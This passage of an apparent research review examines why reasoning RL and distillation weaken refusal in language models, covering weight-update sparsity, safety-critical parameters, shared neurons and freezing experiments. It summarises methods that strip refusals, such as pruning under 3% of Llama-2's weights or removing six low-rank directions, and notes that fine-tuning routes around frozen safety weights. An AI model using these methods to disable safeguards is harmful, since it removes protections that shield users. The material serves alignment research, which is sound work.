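| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | Valley |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Supervised training alone | Little or no drop at the closing tokens, valley |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Supervised training, then reasoning RL | Valley |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Supervised and preference training, then reinforcement learning | Valley |
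| GPT-OSS-20B | Reinforcement learning with a safety judge | Valley |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Reinforcement learning, according to Yin and colleagues | Little or no drop at the closing tokens |

Yin and colleagues also studied two distilled RealSafe-R1 models, along with QwQ, Skywork-OR1 and Hermes 4, which they describe as trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They also put Phi-4-Reasoning in the reinforcement learning group, but Microsoft used only supervised training for it, so its lack of a drop isn't evidence about the effect of rewards.

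Qwen3-Thinking is a better counterexample to the idea that reinforcement learning always causes a drop at the closing tokens, if Yin and colleagues classified it correctly. But a model's developer may combine task-only rewards with safety training, which could prevent or repair the drop, so one safe model is not enough to show that a task-only reward has no effect.

The drops in the distilled models are stronger evidence against a direct effect of the reward, since distillation doesn't use one. The reward could still have had an indirect effect if the distilled models copied a pattern that DeepSeek-R1 had acquired through reinforcement learning. None of the three studies probes R1 itself, whose training also included safety scores.

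The source of the training text may affect these signals, as it affected forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In Ri and colleagues' comparison of several kinds of safety training, training on reasoning traces from other models made the outcome harder to predict at the first token, lowering the AUROC by 0.11, while using the model's own traces left it about as predictable as before. Reasoning RL also uses the model's own text, so it might preserve the early signal better than distillation does, though a math reward could have a different effect from safety training.

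Among these studies, only the comparison between Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning RL. Both models have a valley of similar shape, so the added reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have changed where in the trace the outcome is easiest to predict. Applying Yin and colleagues' method to both models would be more informative. Phi-4-Reasoning has little or no drop at the closing tokens, so a clear drop in Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus would be the first direct evidence that reinforcement learning had produced one.

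## Weight changes and safety-critical parameters

If reasoning and refusal share weights, math training should change the weights that refusal depends on, and freezing those weights should protect refusal. Researchers know how to locate safety-critical parameters, and they have mapped which weights reasoning RL changes. They have rarely, if ever, combined these two lines of work, so most of the direct evidence comes from supervised training.

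### How researchers find safety-critical parameters

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat and its 13B version that matter for refusal but not for general ability. They collected the model's refusals of 420 harmful instructions, along with a set of ordinary instructions and answers. On each set, they gave every weight $W_{ij}$ the score

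$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the negative log-probability of the response. The score estimates how much this loss would change if the weight were zero. They then took the weights with the highest safety scores and dropped any that also scored high on the ordinary instructions.

The second step was needed to preserve most of the model's general ability. When the researchers deleted the top safety weights without it, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell from 58% to about 35%, roughly the level expected from guessing. With the second step, deleting less than 3% of the weights made the model comply with nearly all the harmful instructions while accuracy stayed above 50%.

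That threshold still allows considerable damage. Guessing would score about 38%, so a model at 50% has lost around 40% of its advantage over guessing. The test also counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, even if it rambled. A related method, which removes a few directions, or ranks, from each weight matrix instead of individual weights, gives cleaner results. Wei and colleagues removed six safety-related ranks that didn't overlap with the 96 most important for ordinary instructions, and measured 71% compliance under normal use with no loss of accuracy.

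### How many weights reasoning RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) drew attention to how few weights reinforcement learning seems to change. Later work quotes the share as 5% to 30%. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured it again in public models, counting a weight as changed if its stored value differed at all. The shares below are calculated from their figures.

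| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distillation | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO on math | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | GRPO on mixed tasks | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason, supervised version | Supervised on math | 81% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason, RL version | GRPO on math | 32% |
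| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B | DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on math | 21% |

The before-and-after tests did not establish whether UniReason had any safety training to lose. In the UniReason rows, Zhu and colleagues list its starting model as Qwen3-14B-Base, which had none. UniReason's high compliance rate is therefore not evidence that a task-only reward can remove most of a model's refusals.

The two UniReason models perform similarly at math, so they offer the fairest comparison in the table. Supervised training changed more than twice as many weights as reinforcement learning did. But the difference between the two methods isn't always this clear. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a supervised math model with only 40% of its weights changed and a reinforcement learning model with 53% changed. The paper also ignores changes smaller than 0.00001, which lowers the share for DeepScaleR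 from 46% to 23%. The share of weights changed by reasoning RL is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used to count them.

### Why low precision makes updates look sparse

Much of the apparent sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Training usually keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each weight, but the model runs on a 16-bit version in a format called bfloat16 (BF16). This format has only 7 bits for a number's digits, so the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the weight.

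For a weight near 0.05, the gap between stored values is about 0.00024. With a learning rate of 0.000001, one update moves the precise copy by roughly 0.000001. If the copy starts exactly at a stored value, it needs about 120 updates in the same direction before it rounds to the next one. A weight near 0.001 needs only about four. Two weights can therefore receive identical updates while only the smaller one appears to change.

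*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that more than 99.4% of the 16-bit weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct stayed the same from one GRPO step to the next, although the 32-bit copy kept accumulating small changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same pattern and notes that the underlying 32-bit update can be nearly dense. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. Supervised training often uses a much higher learning rate than RL (fifty times higher in Cheng and colleagues' experiments), so some of the difference between the two may come from the learning rate and not from the reward.

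Rounding affects the model's behavior because the model generates its responses with the 16-bit weights. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) finds that weights that stay stuck for several steps slow down learning. If a developer releases a model in BF16, a weight whose stored value never changed can't have caused any change in refusal.

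### Where the changes occur

Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they measured Jaccard overlap, the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. The average overlap for the query matrices in one block of the model was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for changes at random positions. The other matrices in that block had overlaps of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with chance levels of 0.37 to 0.47.

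Most of the 0.58 overlap between runs would occur by chance. The chance level is 0.43, which implies that each run changed about 60% of the query weights. A weight that changed in one run also changed in another about 73% of the time, so the runs do favor some of the same weights.

Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each weight matrix from only its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and more of the weights that were small to begin with. It also barely rotated the strongest directions, whereas supervised training rotated them substantially.

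To test whether the arrangement of the weights determines where changes occur, the researchers rotated the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the model's output. They also reordered the attention heads in one of these layers. The overlap with the locations changed in an ordinary run then fell to chance in the two layers and stayed high elsewhere. But rotation also alters which individual weights are small, and changes to small weights are the ones that survive rounding, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the strongest directions from that of numerical precision.

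Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, provide good evidence that reasoning RL doesn't need to train particular weights, even if it favors some. They trained small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on math problems and a name-sorting task, updating a random 1% of the weights and freezing the rest. They repeated this with 20 random selections. Nearly all the runs matched or beat training every weight, even though any two selections had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.005, as expected by chance. Training often still worked with 0.05% of the weights, but performance fell sharply at 0.01%.

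Their explanation is that only a few directions of change matter to the model's output at each step. Each direction involves many weights, so almost any random selection of them can approximate the change. They estimated that about 44 directions mattered for the sorting task in a model with 490 million weights.

The result is limited to models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most runs lasted only 100 steps. Training 1% of the weights also required a learning rate 100 times higher, and runs collapsed more often. The result doesn't contradict the overlap between ordinary runs, since training can favor certain weights when all are available and still succeed without them. But it makes unlikely the version of the shared-weights explanation in which a model can't improve at math without changing the particular weights that support refusal.

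Wu and colleagues compared two pairs of reinforcement learning runs. The runs in each pair started from the same model, but their weight updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. Two runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated directions, so their effects on refusal could differ even with the same starting model. Similar effects are also possible, because a small shared component that lowers refusal would barely affect a cosine similarity taken over millions of weights.

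### The overlap that chance would produce

Suppose that reasoning RL changes 20% of a model's weights, about the same share as in Polaris-4B, and that 3% of the weights are safety-critical. A model with 7 billion weights would have 210 million safety-critical ones, and changes that fell at random would alter 20% of these, or 42 million. Finding that training altered 42 million safety-critical weights would therefore be no evidence that math training targets refusal.

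Jaccard overlap can mislead in the opposite direction. In this example it would be only 0.027, which looks negligible even though a fifth of the safety-critical weights changed. Even if all of them had changed, it couldn't exceed 0.15, because the two sets differ so much in size. A more useful measure is the share of safety-critical weights that changed, divided by the share of comparable weights that changed.

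Safety-critical weights should be compared with weights of similar magnitude from the same matrices. The score used by Wei and colleagues multiplies each gradient by the size of the weight, so it favors large weights, and rounding hides changes to large weights most often. Safety-critical weights might therefore change less often than average even if training updated them like any others. With 210 million weights, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. A change rate of 20.1% instead of 20% would be about 36 standard errors above chance if the weights changed independently. Variation between training runs is a better guide to whether a difference matters.

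No published study appears to have measured this overlap for reasoning RL. Zhu et al. and Adewuyi et al. didn't measure safety, and Wei et al. didn't study reasoning training.

### Shared neurons in supervised training

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, studied whether learning to reason makes models comply more often with harmful requests, an effect they call reasoning-induced misalignment. Supervised training on worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, raised harmful compliance by about 5 percentage points on average across eight models. Compliance hardly changed when the models only had to copy text from the same problems, so exposure to math questions alone wasn't responsible.

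The reasoning style in the training data greatly affected harmful compliance. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite solutions to take shortcuts, such as confirming a first answer without checking it. Training on these solutions increased harmful compliance in all eight models, while training on solutions from which GPT-4o-mini had removed such shortcuts reduced it in five of the eight. Distillation can pass on a shortcut-taking style directly, whereas reasoning RL would reinforce it only if it led to more correct answers.

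Yan and colleagues looked for shared neurons by identifying units in the model's feed-forward layers that were much more active when it refused a harmful request than when it didn't. These neurons are activations, whereas Wei and colleagues use the word for individual weights. Setting them to zero raised harmful compliance by 13.3 points and lowered math accuracy by 18.2. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero lowered compliance by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3.

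This intervention shows that the selected neurons contribute to both refusal and math, but they may not be specific to either. Selecting for large activations tends to find neurons that matter for many tasks, much as the top safety weights in Llama-2 also supported general ability. Disabling random neurons with equally large activations would be a fairer control.

The researchers also measured what happened to these neurons during training. If $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the relative fall in activations on harmful requests and $\delta_{\text{math}}$ the relative rise on math problems, their entanglement score is the harmonic mean

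$$\mathrm{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}$$

which is high only if both are. Over the course of training, this score had an average correlation of 0.65 with the rise in harmful compliance in four models, compared with 0.06 when they computed it from random neurons. However, the rise in math activations alone had a correlation of 0.54, so the safety part of the score adds fairly little. In the smallest model, random neurons did nearly as well as the selected ones (0.68 against 0.71). The strongest published correlation, 0.89 in Qwen3-4B, comes from eight checkpoints of training on GSM8K. Any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate across checkpoints, whether or not one causes the other.

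*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports a result that seems to suggest the opposite. Disabling the attention heads most important for reasoning left a probe's accuracy on a safety task close to 100%. But like the probes discussed earlier, this one may show only that the model still recognizes harm. The experiment also disabled parts of a finished model, so it doesn't show what math training would change.

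### Whether safety has its own subspace

If refusal had its own directions in the weights, a developer could remove the part of each math update that fell along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea with supervised training on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. Then they trained the safety-trained models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful examples and compared the two updates.

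Both updates had about as much of their squared size in the candidate subspace as in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Keeping only the part of an update inside the candidate subspace preserved more of both the math gains and the increases in harm than keeping an equal part in random directions. When the researchers trained on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the subspace, both harmfulness and math accuracy fell. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect, so they do not appear to be specific to safety.

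These results may be compatible with the finding that deleting under 3% of Llama-2's weights removes refusal, because the two studies looked for safety-relevant parts differently. Wei and colleagues used the model's responses to find the parts that mattered for refusal, then excluded those needed for other tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues used the directions in which weights changed most during a model's full post-training or during fine-tuning on safe responses. A small safety-specific part could exist outside those directions. Deleting weights also differs from training, since refusal could depend on a few weights whose effect training could override by changing many others.

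### Freezing weights and limiting movement

Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows how often the model then complied with harmful requests.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
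| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing safety weights helped little unless training was very short and about a fifth or more of the weights were frozen. The fall from 53% to 23% came with two thirds of the weights frozen, which would reduce the effect of any training, so it may have little to do with safety weights in particular. Freezing the same number of random weights would show how much of the fall depends on which weights are frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

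Reasoning RL might behave differently, because GRPO trains on the model's own responses and should change their opening words less than supervised training on Alpaca's answers. Freezing safety-critical parameters might therefore still work under a math reward, even though it worked poorly under supervised training. Cho and colleagues also measured only small increases in harmful compliance in safety-trained models, so there would be much less damage to prevent.

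*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* describes an intervention on activations instead of weights, again in supervised training. Fine-tuning on distilled reasoning examples raised compliance with harmful requests from 10.0% to 20.3% in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B version. The direction that separated correct from incorrect reasoning pointed slightly away from the refusal direction, with an average cosine of about 0.13 in magnitude. The researchers added a training penalty for moving activations along the refusal direction, which restored safety in both models and preserved their reasoning benchmark scores.

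The penalty is better evidence of a cause than any correlation because it changed the training itself. But it requires pairs of refusing and complying responses to harmful requests, so it may protect refusal much as a KL penalty on harmful prompts would, regardless of how math training affects shared weights. When the researchers penalized only some layers, the movement could shift to the others, much as fine-tuning got around frozen weights. In the 3B model, average movement along the direction was close to zero even though harmful compliance had doubled.

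The problem was also less general than its name suggests. The paper counts it as present only when safety falls while reasoning holds up or improves. By that criterion, it didn't appear in two runs with a 14B Qwen2.5 model, in Gemma 3 4B or in Ministral 3 3B. If shared weights made the loss of refusal unavoidable, the problem should have appeared more consistently.

### From overlap to cause

Even an overlap well above chance wouldn't show that changes to safety-critical weights reduced refusal. The effect of a change depends on its size and direction as well as its location, as the gradient formula from the theory section implies. A run could alter every safety-critical weight and have the effects cancel out or make refusal more likely. Refusal could also fall without any change to those weights, as it did in the earlier toy model.

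Researchers could test the role of safety-critical weights without further training by comparing a safety-trained model, such as Cho and colleagues' 32B model, before and after GRPO on math. They would identify the safety-critical weights in the starting model, then reset only those weights in the trained model to their original values. If refusals returned while math accuracy held, the changes to those weights would be necessary for the loss of refusals. Resetting an equal number of other weights, matched for layer, magnitude and size of change, would show whether the effect depended on which weights were reset.

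The reverse experiment would copy only the changes to safety-critical weights into the starting model. If the starting model's refusal rate then fell as far as the trained model's, those changes would be enough to explain the loss. If neither the resets nor the copies had more effect than the matched controls, the loss would have to come from changes to the other weights or from the combination of changes to both groups.

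Freezing the same weights during GRPO would test whether training can still reduce refusals by changing other weights. The results of Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that freezing them would do little harm to math performance, since a model that can learn by updating a random 1% of its weights should be able to learn by updating 97%. Researchers should compare checkpoints with equal math accuracy, because if the partly frozen model learned more slowly, its refusals would also have had less opportunity to decline. If refusals fell just as far with the safety-critical weights frozen, changes to those weights wouldn't be the reason that reasoning RL reduces refusals, even if ordinary training changes many of them.
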